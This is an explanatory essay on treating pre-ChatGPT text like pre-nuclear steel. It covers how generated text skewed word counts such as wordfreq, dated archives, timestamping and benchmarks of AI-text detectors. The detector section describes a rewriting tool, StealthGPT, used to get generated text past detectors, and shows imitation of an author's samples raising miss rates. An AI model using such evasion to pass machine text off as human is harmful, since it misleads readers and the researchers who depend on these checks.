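# Text from before ChatGPT as "low-background steel"

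## How fallout got into steel, and how the comparison with text arose

Low-background steel was made before the first nuclear explosions in 1945, so it lacks the radioactive traces that fallout left in later steel. Since late 2022, people have compared it to text from before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, because readers can assume that humans wrote nearly all of that text.

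### How steel picks up radioactivity

A blast furnace turns iron ore into pig iron, which is about 4 per cent carbon and very brittle. Steelmakers burn off most of that carbon by blowing gas into the molten metal. In the Bessemer process, used from 1856 until the middle of the twentieth century, the gas was air. Air carries fine dust, and some of it stays in the metal. After the Trinity test of 16 July 1945 and the roughly two thousand nuclear explosions that followed, the dust included radionuclides, unstable atoms that give off radiation as they decay. The basic oxygen process, which spread from the 1950s, uses pure oxygen and largely avoids this contamination, though the blast furnace still runs on hot air.

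Cobalt-60 is the most important radionuclide here. *60Co Contamination in Iron and Steel* (2013), a Sandia National Laboratories briefing for the US Department of Homeland Security, says that cobalt stays in the molten metal because it bonds and melts much as iron does, while caesium-137 leaves with the furnace dust and radium-226 ends up in the slag. Later processing doesn't remove the cobalt. Cobalt-60 has a half-life of 5.3 years, and each decay releases gamma rays.

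The radiation dose to someone standing next to a steel girder is trivial, but the same radiation is a problem for physicists trying to detect very rare events, because a gamma ray from the detector's own shield can deposit about as much energy as the particle they are looking for. Some of the events they look for in underground laboratories may happen once a year in a tonne of detector material, so a few stray counts a day from the walls would hide them.

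Steel also picked up radioactivity from sources other than fallout. From the 1950s, furnace operators set small pellets of cobalt-60 into the brick lining of their blast furnaces and monitored them with a radiation counter outside. As the bricks wore away, the pellets dropped into the iron and melted into the product. The reading fell, and the operator knew to shut the furnace down before molten metal burst through the wall. Scrap was another source of contamination, because hospitals and factories occasionally lose radioactive sources, and some of these get melted down with the scrap. In 1983 the Auburn Steel Company found that it had melted a source of about 25 curies or more into over 100 tons of steel. The clean-up shut the plant for 28 days and cost more than $2 million.

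Steelmakers routinely remelt old steel, so traces from both routes have spread through most of the world's supply. Sandia National Laboratories give this recycling as the reason pre-1945 warships became valuable, and no longer count fallout in the air as a significant source of contamination. The popular story, in which the bombs contaminated the air and the air contaminated the steel, is true but leaves out recycling.

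### Who wanted old steel, and why the need faded

The few customers included physicists, who wanted clean steel for experiments on dark matter and other rare events, and health physicists, who wanted it for whole-body counters, which measure the radioactivity inside a living person. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, in the United States, built a shielded room from the hull of the scrapped battleship USS Indiana, with about 30 cm of plating to keep out stray radiation. Electronic Design's *Why Pre-Nuclear Steel Matters for Ultra-Sensitive Radiation Detectors* explains that such steel usually served as a shield or support around the detector and seldom as its working part.

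The best-known source was Scapa Flow, a natural harbour in Orkney, where the crews of the German High Seas Fleet sank 52 of their own ships in 1919. Salvage firms raised much of the fleet for ordinary scrap in the 1920s and 1930s, as Everything Everywhere's *Low Background Steel* recounts, and the wrecks they left behind later supplied low-background steel. The trade was always small. Swan writes in *Epochs of contamination*, a Lab News column, that science needed fairly little of the steel and one battleship would make a great many Geiger counters, so the price reflected the difficulty of retrieving it. When scavengers stripped Second World War wrecks in the Java Sea, some people suspected a market in low-background steel, but the archaeologist Andrew Brockman thought conventional salvage was a more likely motive.

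Then the air got cleaner. The radiation dose to people from atmospheric weapons tests peaked at 0.11 millisieverts a year, on top of a natural background of 2.40. It began to fall in 1963, when the Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty ended most testing above ground, and by 2008 it was down to 0.005. These figures don't directly measure contamination in steel, but cobalt-60 decays faster than most of what the bombs left behind. The cobalt-60 that the tests had put into the air by 1963 has since gone through almost twelve half-lives, and less than one part in three thousand remains.

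Measurements on the metal itself are better evidence, and they come mostly from physicists who could not find a clean vessel. *Low Background Stainless Steel for the Pressure Vessel* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2016) describes the search for steel for PandaX-II, a dark matter experiment that monitors a tank of liquid xenon in a deep underground laboratory in China. The team tested eight samples of stainless steel from the open market and found between 6 and 75 millibecquerels per kilogram (mBq/kg) of cobalt-60, along with enough other contamination to rule out all eight. At 1 mBq/kg, each kilogram of steel produces about 86 decays a day.

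The Zhang team therefore had some steel made with a metals research institute in Beijing. They started from very pure iron, chromium and nickel, checked the crucible's log to confirm that cobalt had never been melted in it, rinsed it with a batch of molten iron, and melted the metals under vacuum. They detected no cobalt-60 in the 18 kg pilot ingot, which put it below about 0.5 mBq/kg. The more telling result came from a large commercial steelworks that was already making stainless steel for nuclear reactors from fresh ore, without scrap. Its 40 to 50 ton crucible had been used for a long time, its workers did not rinse it, and the alloying metals were kept outdoors. The cobalt-60 level in this steel was also low, at around 1 mBq/kg. Modern air therefore adds very little, and the Zhang team attributed the low levels to leaving out scrap.

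Other surveys are consistent with this. In *Assay of low-background stainless steel by smelting for the neutrino experiment* (2018), Hussain, Zeng and colleagues measured 2.0 and 2.4 mBq/kg in two custom-made steels and 22 and 35 mBq/kg in two commercial ones, though they warn that their commercial samples may not be typical. *Reference measurements of low levels of 60Co in steel* (2004) describes a German survey of commercial steel that found levels on the order of 10 mBq/kg. A physicist who wants clean steel today can order it, or use copper or titanium instead. Some demand for the old metal survives, but salvaging it from shipwrecks is no longer necessary.

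### From steel to text

A language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text which words tend to follow which, and can then write new text by predicting one word, or piece of a word, at a time. The text it learns from is its corpus, a word linguists also use for any text they collect to study. Much of the text in the largest corpora comes from the public web. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019 and a stronger model, GPT-3, in 2020, but according to LIMSWiki's *Large language model*, it was ChatGPT, in late 2022, that drew wide public attention. It let anyone with a browser produce fluent paragraphs in seconds.

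Many people put text generated by ChatGPT online. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users had posted thousands of its answers to Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. The site banned such answers. Its moderators, quoted by Willison (2022), explained that the answers were often wrong but usually looked right, and that checking them required someone who knew the subject.

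The comparison with steel appeared the same week. On 5 December 2022 Kyle McDonald, a programmer and artist, wrote on Twitter that particle detectors need steel from before the nuclear age and that future AI might likewise need training data from before 2022. A user of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, made much the same remark that month, and on 21 December another user asked in an "Ask HN" thread whether AI had ended the "low background radiation" era of the internet. In 2023 the idea spread to blogs. Rickard (2023), in *The Low-Background Steel of AI*, applied it to training data and observed that some workers paid to label such data by hand were already using language models to do it.

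By March 2025 the comparison was familiar enough to be the subject of a long essay. In *The New Pre-Nuclear Steel*, Pant (2025), a former technology chief of The New York Times, urged publishers to look after their old archives. He credited much of the idea's spread to John Graham-Cumming of the internet company Cloudflare, who also runs lowbackgroundsteel.ai, a site that points to collections of older text. Pant named no inventor, and there does not seem to be one. He thought that several people had arrived at the comparison independently, and took this as a sign that it was true. But they may have been reading the same things, since the Wikipedia article on low-background steel was on the front page of Hacker News in July 2020 and a good many programmers therefore knew the story.

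### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Most parts of the comparison are easy to match. ChatGPT's release corresponds to the Trinity test, and generated text, meaning text that a language model produced even if a person later edited it, corresponds to the fallout. The old hull plate corresponds to text already in its present form before the release, or pre-2022 text for short, though writers draw the line at slightly different dates. The instrument is harder to match. For McDonald it was a future AI model. Pant lists model training too, but alongside linguistic research, historical records and works of reference, which are quite different uses.

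The starting date is less clear for text than for steel. The first nuclear bomb exploded in July 1945, but people were putting output from GPT-2 and GPT-3 on web pages before most of the public had heard of either model. This weakens the comparison only slightly if there was little early generated text.

A larger difference is that fallout faded. Governments stopped most atmospheric testing, and a steel plate from 1960 has by now lost nearly all its original cobalt-60 to decay. Generated text doesn't decay, and people add more of it every day. In this respect it is more like contaminated scrap than fallout. Steelmakers spread old contamination by melting scrap into new steel, and developers who train on the web feed the output of earlier models to later ones. Some researchers expect this loop to end in "model collapse", a loss of quality and variety over successive generations.

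Clean text is also much harder to identify than clean steel. A patient physicist can detect a single millibecquerel in a kilogram of steel, so it doesn't matter when the steel was made. Pant concedes that no instrument is that good for prose, so buyers have to rely on the date it was written. He is less convincing when he says that steel, unlike writing, cannot be produced without exposure to today's atmosphere. The PandaX-II vessel is evidence that the atmosphere hardly matters any more. Clean steel is still being made and people still write without machines, but a buyer cannot easily check that new text is human.

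Cobalt-60 in a shield is simply bad for the experiment, but it is not obvious that machine-made text always harms the models trained on it. Rickard wondered whether machine-made data might turn out to have fewer mistakes than human data, and asked whether spell-checkers had made the latest models any worse.

Text also differs from steel in that using it does not deplete it. Once a laboratory has cut up a battleship for its shielded room, no other laboratory can have those plates, but thousands of researchers can use the same copy of an old encyclopedia. The stock of pre-2022 text cannot grow, and some of it will vanish as websites close. If it ever becomes expensive, it will be because somebody owns the rights or holds the only copy.

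Unlike steel, text goes out of date. A slab of 1910 armour plate shields a detector as well now as it would have done then, or slightly better. A corpus that stops in November 2022 covers no later events or discoveries and contains no words coined since, so it describes the present a little less well every year. This doesn't matter to someone studying how people wrote in 2015, but it nearly rules the corpus out for someone who wants a model that can discuss this year's news.

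How well the comparison fits depends mainly on who wants the old text, because few users needed old steel. Contaminated steel is perfectly good for bridges, and the world kept making it by the million tonnes, while a few laboratories put a few hundred tonnes of steel from salvaged warships and other old sources around their instruments. A company training a language model wants text in bulk, much as a shipyard wants steel, so McDonald's version of the comparison, though it came first, is a loose fit. The comparison better fits a researcher who wants a modest, well-dated quantity of old text as a baseline for newer writing. A commenter in the discussion thread *Why wordfreq will not be updated*, about a word-counting project that its maintainer froze in 2024, thought that human and machine writing could no longer be separated, and that only pre-2022 text, "like pre-atomic steel", still offered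 a baseline independent of the machines.

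## How generated text distorts word counts: the end of wordfreq

The word-counting project that the thread discussed is wordfreq, a free Python programming library that estimates how often people use a given word in a given language. It covers more than 40 languages, and its data stop at about 2021. Robyn Speer, who built it with colleagues at the text-analysis company Luminoso, announced in September 2024 that she would not update the data again.

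### What a list of word frequencies is for

Programs that search or sort text need to identify which words carry information. ConceptNet's *wordfreq*, the 2015 blog post that introduced the library, gives the example of a product review containing the words "use" and "defective". "Defective" is much rarer in general and gives much more information about the product. A program needs word counts from a wide range of text to detect this, because "defective" might be common in a collection of complaints.

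Psychologists need the same lists. *Moving beyond Kucera and Francis* (Brysbaert and New, 2009) calls word frequency the most important variable in research on word processing and memory. In one standard experiment, people see a string of letters and press a button to show whether it is a real word, and they answer faster when the word is common. Researchers studying any other property of words therefore have to account for frequency first. Researchers of culture also count words to learn what people are talking about. *Generative AI* (Kane, Correia and colleagues, 2025) mentions work on how the public reacts to economic policy and to how films portray animals.

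Word counts from a single source mostly reflect that source. When the wordfreq team looked at Wikipedia alone, "census", "1945" and "stub" seemed to be very common English words. In Google Books, the heart drug propranolol appeared ten times as often as "lol". Twitter had far too many ram emoji because a member of the band One Direction once posted a row of them and his fans reposted it.

The remedy was to combine many sources. Speer's documentation for *wordfreq* lists eight kinds: Wikipedia, film and television subtitles, news, books, web pages, Twitter, Reddit, and a miscellaneous category containing one Chinese word list. English uses seven of these, while fourteen languages have only three.

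The library can give its results on the Zipf scale, which is the base-10 logarithm of a word's occurrences per billion words. A word that occurs once per million words has a Zipf frequency of 3, and each additional point means a tenfold increase. "The" has a value of 7.73, or roughly one in every nineteen words. "Frequency" has a value of 4.36, or about 23 occurrences per million words.

### How the averaging works

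Speer compares her way of combining the sources to the scoring of Olympic figure skating. For each word, she drops the highest and lowest frequencies and averages the rest. She then rescales the list so that the frequencies add up to 1.

As an invented example, suppose seven sources each record a word once per million words, which gives it a Zipf frequency of 3.0. If the word becomes ten times as common in one source, the rule discards that source and the result doesn't change, so the rule can handle the ram emoji. But if the word becomes ten times as common in three sources, the rule discards only one of them, along with one of the unchanged sources. The remaining values are 10, 10, 1, 1 and 1, which average 4.6 per million, and the Zipf frequency rises to about 3.66. (This ignores rescaling, which hardly matters when only one word changes.) The problem is worse in a language with three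 sources, because the rule keeps only the middle value. If two of the three are contaminated, the result is 10 per million, a Zipf frequency of 4.0.

The rule therefore guards against one odd source but not against a shift that several sources share. This is usually what someone counting words wants. For example, "covid" rose everywhere in 2020 because people really were using the word. But the rule can't distinguish a word that people took up everywhere from one that language models wrote everywhere.

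### Speer's three reasons

Speer's notice, *Why wordfreq will not be updated*, gives generated text as its first reason. She had taken her web pages from OSCAR, a large collection of text from the open web, and she wrote that the web was now full of "slop" that nobody had written and that skewed the counts. As an example, she cited Philip Shapira's report that ChatGPT overused "delve", and she said this had made the word about ten times as common overall.

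Speer's next reason was that data had become harder to get. Twitter ended free access to its data feed in February 2023, and Reddit began restricting access to its own that April, according to Research Live's *Language research project ceases as generative AI has 'polluted the data'*. Speer complained that Reddit now sold its archives at a price only OpenAI would pay. She thought that even if X, formerly Twitter, reopened its feed, it would have nothing valuable to offer.

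Her last reason was personal. She wrote that generative AI was taking over her field and its money. People had once rarely objected to someone collecting text in many languages, but now they suspected the collector of building a plagiarism machine, and she thought they were right to. She did not want to make anything that others could confuse with generative AI or that might benefit it. Near the end she wrote, "OpenAI and Google can collect their own damn data," in a passage that Language Hat's *Wordfreq Shuts Down* reproduces.

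The headlines mentioned only the complaint about generated text. 404 Media's *Project Analyzing Human Language Usage Shuts Down* began by reporting that AI spam had made the project useless. But Speer stopped updating the data and left the library online. Python's package index later recorded about 408,000 downloads in one month, though automated systems probably made many of them.

The headlines also omitted how much of wordfreq was already fixed. Its book counts came from a 2012 edition of Google Books, much of its news from 2014 and most of its subtitles from 2018, so generated text could not affect them. Four of the seven English sources were still live, but the closures of 2023 removed Twitter and Reddit, leaving only Wikipedia and the web. If a word rose from one to ten per million in those two and stayed at one per million in the other five, the averaging rule would give 2.8 per million,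 or a Zipf frequency of about 3.45. Seven languages, including Icelandic, Romanian and Vietnamese, have only Wikipedia, subtitles and the web, so for them the two live sources would outweigh the subtitles. Speer could have looked for newer books and subtitles, but even if the web had contained no generated text, she would have lost Twitter and Reddit, her two main sources of informal writing.

Some readers thought the web had deteriorated long before ChatGPT. In the Hacker News thread about the notice, *Why wordfreq will not be updated*, one commenter blamed Google's ranking rules for filling the web with repeated keywords and one-sentence paragraphs meant for a search engine. Another remembered older pages that hid the same keyword hundreds of times in white text on a white background. Speer wrote that spam had always been in her sources, but that it had been manageable and often easy to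 identify.

A reply in the thread argued that people had written most of the old spam, so its everyday words occurred at fairly normal rates. A better answer seems to follow from the averaging rule. Keyword stuffing mainly inflates the names of things for sale, and mainly on web pages, which count as one source. Models can inflate the same verbs and adjectives in web pages, encyclopedia articles and online comments at once. The objectors are right that the old counts were never clean, and Speer says it is unclear how to measure the accuracy of her lists.

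### Measuring the change in scientific papers

The best measurements of the distortion come from scientific writing. Speer did not use journals as a source, but they have reliable dates and millions of articles. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) uses a method modelled on estimates of excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers took 15.1 million English abstracts from 2010 to 2024 from PubMed, an index of biomedical research. For each word, they calculated the share of abstracts containing it in 2021 and in 2022, extended the straight line through those two points to 2024, and compared the result with the actual share. They left 2023 out of the baseline because ChatGPT might already have affected it.

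"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, and "underscores" in almost 14 times as many. More common words are a better measure of the scale of the change. "Potential" appeared in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than expected, so if models caused the excess, they were used on at least 5.2 per cent of all abstracts. Kobak and colleagues then raised this minimum by counting abstracts that contained any word from a list. A list of 291 rare words gave 13.6 per cent, and a list of ten common words, none of them on the first list, gave 13.4 per cent. Their final estimate was at least 13.5 per cent of the abstracts published in 2024. The same calculation with four words for the pandemic and its virus gives 6.9 per cent for 2021.

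The pandemic had added words for new subjects, such as "remdesivir", but the excess words of 2024 were nearly all words of style, and two thirds of them were verbs. The change therefore affects some uses of word counts more than others. Kane and colleagues expect researchers who track topics such as climate change to find much the same trends as before, and linguists to be affected more. A program that looks for "defective" in product reviews should be almost unaffected.

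The figure of 13.5 per cent is a floor, and probably a long way below the truth. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, show why. Let *f* be the share of papers that contain a given marker word, *h* the share that would contain it if people had written everything unaided, *m* the share among papers written with a model's help, and *b* the proportion of papers that had such help. Then:

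*f* = (1 − *b*)*h* + *bm*, and so *b* = (*f* − *h*) / (*m* − *h*)

Nobody can observe *m*, but it can't be more than 1, so *b* must be at least (*f* − *h*) / (1 − *h*). In December 2025, 50 per cent of abstracts contained the word "these", against an expected 33 per cent. Subtraction gives a minimum of 17 per cent, while the formula gives 0.17/0.67, or 25 per cent. Holzwarth and colleagues then pooled many marker words, so that almost any paper written with a model's help would contain at least one. That brings *m* close to 1, so the formula gives an estimate of *b* instead of only a minimum. They estimated that 89 per cent of full papers showed signs of model-assisted writing by the end of 2025.

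One polished paragraph is enough for a paper to count, so this doesn't mean that models wrote 89 per cent of the words. In random passages of 255 words, the estimate was 68 per cent for discussion sections and 32 per cent for methods sections. The method also depends on older text for its baseline, a line fitted to the years 2018 to 2022 and extended to 2025. Holzwarth and colleagues admit that the line becomes less reliable the further it is extended, because people's own vocabulary changes as well.

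Speer would have had trouble correcting for the words that models overuse, because those words keep changing. In *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, Thelwall and Kousha (2026) searched 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI for 80 words associated with LLMs. "Delve" appeared in 0.5 per cent of articles in 2021, 4.9 per cent in 2024 and 2.1 per cent in 2025. "Underscores" rose from 0.8 per cent in 2021 to 22.8 per cent in 2025 and was still rising. Thirty of the 80 words became less common in the last year.

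Researchers disagree about why "delve" became less common. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) found that its use in abstracts on the preprint server arXiv began to decline in April 2024, very soon after other researchers had pointed out words that ChatGPT overuses. "Significant", which ChatGPT also overuses but few readers would find suspicious, kept rising. Geng and Trotta concluded that authors were removing words that might suggest they had used ChatGPT. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, supports a different explanation. Only some of the notorious words declined in those papers. Authors trying to avoid suspicion should have dropped them all, so newer models had probably stopped producing the ones that declined.

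The timing supports Geng and Trotta's explanation for the spring of 2024, because OpenAI did not release its next major model, GPT-4o, until May. Changes in the models may well have contributed to the later decline. In an expanded version of their 2024 paper, *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues found that GPT-5 favours "delve" much less than its predecessors did.

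### When people pick up the words

Counts like these mix model-generated text with text by people who have picked up the words that models use often. Kobak and colleagues could not separate the two, though they guessed that this borrowing had a much smaller and slower effect. Unscripted conversation is a better place to look for borrowing, since nobody can paste a chatbot's answer into it.

For *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025), Anderson, Galpin and Juzek collected 22.1 million words from conversational podcasts, mostly about science and technology, half from before 2022 and half from after it. Of 20 words that models favour, 14 became more common and six less. Together, the 20 words showed a moderate rise, while 87 synonyms showed no clear trend. "Surpass" and "boast" more than doubled in frequency, while "realm" and "crucial" fell. "Delve" rose by 47 per cent, but it occurred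 so rarely that chance could explain the increase. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether the models caused the change.

Yakura and colleagues had much more speech, 737,083 hours of podcasts, which they screened for spontaneous talk with software that was about 90 per cent accurate. They compared each word with a weighted blend of other words whose use had followed the same course before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" rose to about 44 per cent above its comparison 13 to 18 months after the release, then later fell to 15 per cent below it. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained elevated. When the team reran the analysis with 28 earlier, false release dates, the words most typical of ChatGPT showed no rise.

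They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot to use only one of two synonyms, for instance "mug" and never "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the players described new pictures with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the other one 23 per cent. So people pick up words from a chatbot, at least for a few minutes. The podcasts cover years, but they can't show whether a particular speaker got "meticulous" from a chatbot, a colleague or a magazine.

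If this influence is real, removing every generated sentence from a corpus would not bring back the word frequencies of 2021, because people themselves now say "meticulous" more often. A list of how people use words should include that change, even if they picked it up from generated text, and a list that stops in 2021 can't. Speer's word "polluted" fits the generated pages but not this change in people's own usage.

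### Counting words after 2021

Speer wrote that she didn't think anyone had reliable information about how humans had used language since 2021. This is too strong for speech, because the podcast studies provide such information, though only for some kinds of spoken English. Other people have also kept making frequency lists. *Beyond Film Subtitles* (2024) presents TUBELEX, a set of word counts from YouTube subtitles in Chinese, English, Indonesian, Japanese and Spanish. These counts correlate with how quickly people recognise words about as well as the best lists from film subtitles do. But YouTube contains generated text too. A commenter in the *Why wordfreq will not be updated* thread complained of channels that post a product review every ten minutes, with an artificial voice reading an artificial script.

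Researchers have also kept counting words in news. *From Word of the Year to Word of the Week* (Herman, Jakubíček and colleagues, 2025) describes the Trend Corpora, which cover 25 languages and take in up to 180,000 new articles on a weekday. The English corpus holds about 100 billion words and punctuation marks. Staff check each website by hand before adding it, and they exclude machine-generated sites and articles. Another collection, News on the Web, adds between 6 and 10 million words of English every night. Some well-known resources have stopped, though: the Corpus of Contemporary American English, which balances fiction, speech, journalism and academic prose, ends in 2019, and the Google Books counts end in 2022.

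It is fairly easy to exclude a website written entirely by a machine, but not a paragraph that a reporter asked a chatbot to tidy. Kane and colleagues still consider newspapers and books from large publishers relatively safe, because editors oversee them. They rank Wikipedia a little lower, since its rules against generated articles are hard to enforce, and they worry most about social media. This ranking is based on judgement rather than measurement, and the biomedical journals in which Holzwarth and colleagues found so much model-assisted writing also have editors. For written language, Speer's claim was probably too sweeping in 2024, but it has since become harder to dispute.

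## Collections of pre-2022 text, and what a date can prove

If nobody can confirm that a person wrote a new text, researchers can use text from before ChatGPT's release instead. The website lowbackgroundsteel.ai lists places to find it. John Graham-Cumming, a British programmer and former chief technology officer of Cloudflare, set up the site in March 2023 but didn't announce it on his blog until June 2025.

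*Scientists once hoarded pre-nuclear steel; now we're hoarding pre-AI content* (Edwards, 2025) presented the site as a time capsule of human creativity. Graham-Cumming described it more plainly on his blog, writing that the idea was "to point to sources of text, images and video" from before AI-generated material became widespread. In the Hacker News thread about the announcement, he added that he wanted to keep track of "stuff that we know humans made". When another user said they were not as "allergic" to AI content as some people, he replied that he wasn't allergic to it either.

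### What is on the list

For most purposes, the best collection of human writing on the list is a copy of Wikipedia from August 2022, about three months before ChatGPT was released. It is large, covers nearly every subject and has a firm date.

In February 2020 GitHub, a company that hosts software projects, copied public code from its site for its Arctic Code Vault. It put the copy on film and stored the reels in a disused coal mine in Svalbard. The copy happens to predate GitHub's Copilot, a tool that writes code with a language model. A first version came out in June 2021, so a copy of the site from August 2022 would already include some of Copilot's output.

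Project Gutenberg offers free electronic books, most of them old enough to be out of copyright in the United States. A novel such as *Middlemarch* predates language models, but volunteers still add and correct files, and the catalogue pages now carry automatically generated summaries. A copy of the whole site made today will therefore include some generated text.

The list also includes the Library of Congress's photographs, which have little text to count beyond their captions, and wordfreq, which gives word frequencies but not the sentences they were counted from.

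There is a case for saving chatbot answers instead of pre-2022 text. Old novels and Wikipedia dumps exist in many copies, while most chatbot answers appear in private conversations that no library collects. Historians of the 2020s will want to know what answers people got from chatbots about an illness or an election, and once a company has withdrawn a model, nobody outside the company can produce those answers again. An archive could keep both kinds of text if it labelled each one with its source, so the two aims compete only for money and storage.

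### How a date works as evidence

A date can show that a person wrote a text only if the text existed in its present wording by that date and no program in use by then could have written it.

The date printed on a live web page is weak evidence for the first of these, because the site's owner typed it in and may have changed the page since. For example, *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), which assembled human writing for a test, had to exclude some web text from before 2022 because it had AI-written summaries attached.

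A snapshot is safer because somebody else made it on a known day and had no stake in the page's content. The best-known snapshots are in the Wayback Machine, a public collection of old web pages run by the Internet Archive, a non-profit library. The research group Epoch AI took human-written passages from blogs and fiction from Wayback Machine copies made before 2022, and a coding agent checked each passage against its source. Wikipedia falls in between because its live articles change constantly, but the site keeps nearly every earlier version with the time of each edit.

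A reader of a snapshot still has to trust the archive not to have altered it. Cryptographic timestamping removes most of the need for that trust. It works like this:

1. The owner of a file runs it through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing one comma gives a completely different string, and with a good hash function nobody has a practical way of making two files that share one.
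2. The owner sends the string, but not the file, to a timestamping service.
3. The service adds the date and time and signs the result with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key.
4. Years later, somebody who has the file runs the same hash function on it. If the strings match and the signature is good, the file existed on that date and nobody has changed it since.

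A dishonest service could still sign a false date, so some services also publish their hashes where they can't change them later. Surety, an American company, began printing a hash in the classified pages of The New York Times in 1995. One published hash can cover any number of files. The service groups the files' hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the process with the results until one hash remains. For a million files this takes 20 rounds, and the owner of any file needs only 20 other hashes to show that it was included.

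A timestamp proves that a file existed by a certain day, but not who wrote it. An essay that a model produced today can also have a valid timestamp. And a stamp made today on a file from 2015 shows only that the file existed by today. A commenter in the Hacker News thread wished that people had timestamped all available data in about 2015. In 2017 the programmer Peter Todd did part of this by recording hashes for about 750 million of the Internet Archive's files with a single entry in Bitcoin's public ledger. For most other old text, the evidence of its date is printed copies, backups and the word of whoever kept them.

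### Machine-made text from before ChatGPT

A pre-2022 date does not guarantee that no program wrote the text, because programs were publishing prose long before then. In 2002, a program called Rambot used census tables to write about 30,000 English Wikipedia articles on American towns, which is probably why "census" seemed so common to the wordfreq team. The August 2022 snapshot also includes those articles.

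Machine translation is a larger problem, because people have been putting its output online for about as long as the web has existed. Desai and colleagues started with 11,689 documents that their sources labelled as fully human. For the part of their test that needed certainty, they dropped 2,002 of these, including everything not in English, because they suspected translation software had produced some of it. They also found machine-translated spam in web text from before 2022.

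Language models were in public use well before ChatGPT. Willison (2024) found an Internet Archive copy from July 2019 of Text Synth, a website that writes text with GPT-2. The page listed the site's speed as 40 words a second on four processor cores. Running without a break, the site could have written about 3.5 million words a day.

It is hard to measure how much of this reached the web. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran detectors on 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of the web taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimated that the share of pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text grew by 0.2 percentage points a year until February 2023 and had reached about 24 per cent by August 2026.

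The growth since 2023 is far too large to be detector error, but the early figures are weak evidence of how clean the old web was. Visokay and colleagues assumed that pages from before 2022 contained very little generated text, and used those pages to estimate how often the detectors wrongly flagged human writing. They therefore counted any real machine text on those pages as error. Even after they corrected for wrong flags, their estimates for 2019 range from 0.8 to 4.9 per cent, depending on how well connected a site was. Hardly anyone was publishing GPT-2's output that year, so most of this must be leftover error, or older kinds of machine text that the detectors also flag.

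The right cut-off date depends on how much contamination a user can tolerate. ChatGPT's release is a reasonable choice for someone who wants a great deal of text and can accept a small contaminated fraction. Someone who needs near certainty should choose an earlier date, though the text will then lack recent vocabulary. A corpus that stops before 2020, for example, doesn't contain the word "covid".

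### How later text gets into old collections

Some later text gets into a collection even with a strict cut-off date, as people who train language models on historical writing have found. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a corpus of 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918, and models trained only on that corpus. Some of the texts came from Wolne Lektury, an online library of Polish literature. The team dated these texts by the literary period the library lists for each work, so a modern translation of an old work could be dated as old.

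The team later identified 90 documents that had passed the date check but were certainly too recent. It estimates that known later text makes up between 0.04 and 0.38 per cent of the corpus, or very roughly 1 to 12 million words. The higher figure may be too high, since it counts all works by anyone who lived past 1918, some of which may be older. The team also warns that its search, which looked for modern words and mentions of later dates, would have missed any later text that contained neither.

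*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes smaller leaks of the same sort. Scans of old books include ownership stamps, catalogue numbers and donors' notes that libraries added later, and processing can leave web addresses in the text. The team filtered these out where it could, but says removing them all remains difficult.

In both cases the catalogue gave the date of the original work, but the copy included text added later. An old novel with a 2024 introduction would cause the same problem in a collection of pre-2022 text, and would be harder to catch. Searching for "television" will find a good deal of writing from after 1918, but few words distinguish writing from 2024 from writing from 2021 as clearly.

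### Detectors

A date can't show whether text written since 2022 is human or generated, so people use detectors, which give each text a score. The user chooses a threshold and rejects whatever scores above it. A lower threshold catches more generated text but also rejects more human writing.

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and a free one, RoBERTa, whose makers had trained it on GPT-2's output. They used 1,992 human passages, from novels to restaurant reviews, and had four models write a counterpart to each. With the threshold at the middle of the scale, the error rates were:

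| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | Generated passages missed, by model |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3 to 2.7% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 2.7 to 37.3% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3 to 2.9% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 0.5 to 1.8% |

RoBERTa missed little because it flagged nearly everything. OriginalityAI did much better once Jabarian and Imas had tuned its threshold for each kind of writing, missing at most 4.5 per cent. Pangram's zero errors in 1,992 passages are still compatible with a true rate of about 0.15 per cent. It also wrongly flagged 2.5 per cent of restaurant reviews shorter than 50 words. Jabarian and Imas then ran the generated passages through StealthGPT, a program that rewrites text to get it past detectors. GPTZero missed about half or more of the rewritten passages in most categories, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages.

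By November 2026 a general-purpose model could do as well as a specialised detector. Desai and colleagues, one of whom works for the company that makes the detector Pangram, tested ten models on 36,427 documents, using a single prompt. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97 per cent of the fully generated texts, the same as Pangram's latest version. It wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents, or 0.01 per cent, and Pangram flagged none.

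Texts that a person had drafted and a model had then rewritten or polished were harder to detect. The three best models recognised only 81 to 83 per cent of these, though the lightest edits in one dataset changed about 2 per cent of the words. Imitation also makes detection harder. The Decoder reported that in Epoch AI's test, three commercial detectors missed at most 0.7 per cent of ordinary generated text, but far more when the models generating the text had five samples of an author's prose to copy.

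Old dates can also mislead a model used as a detector. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes cited a date in a text as evidence that the text predated language models. When it did so for texts that a person had drafted and a model had written up, its accuracy fell from 80 to 35 per cent. This seems to affect only a few cases. When Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, each of the three best models changed at most four of its verdicts on who wrote the prose.

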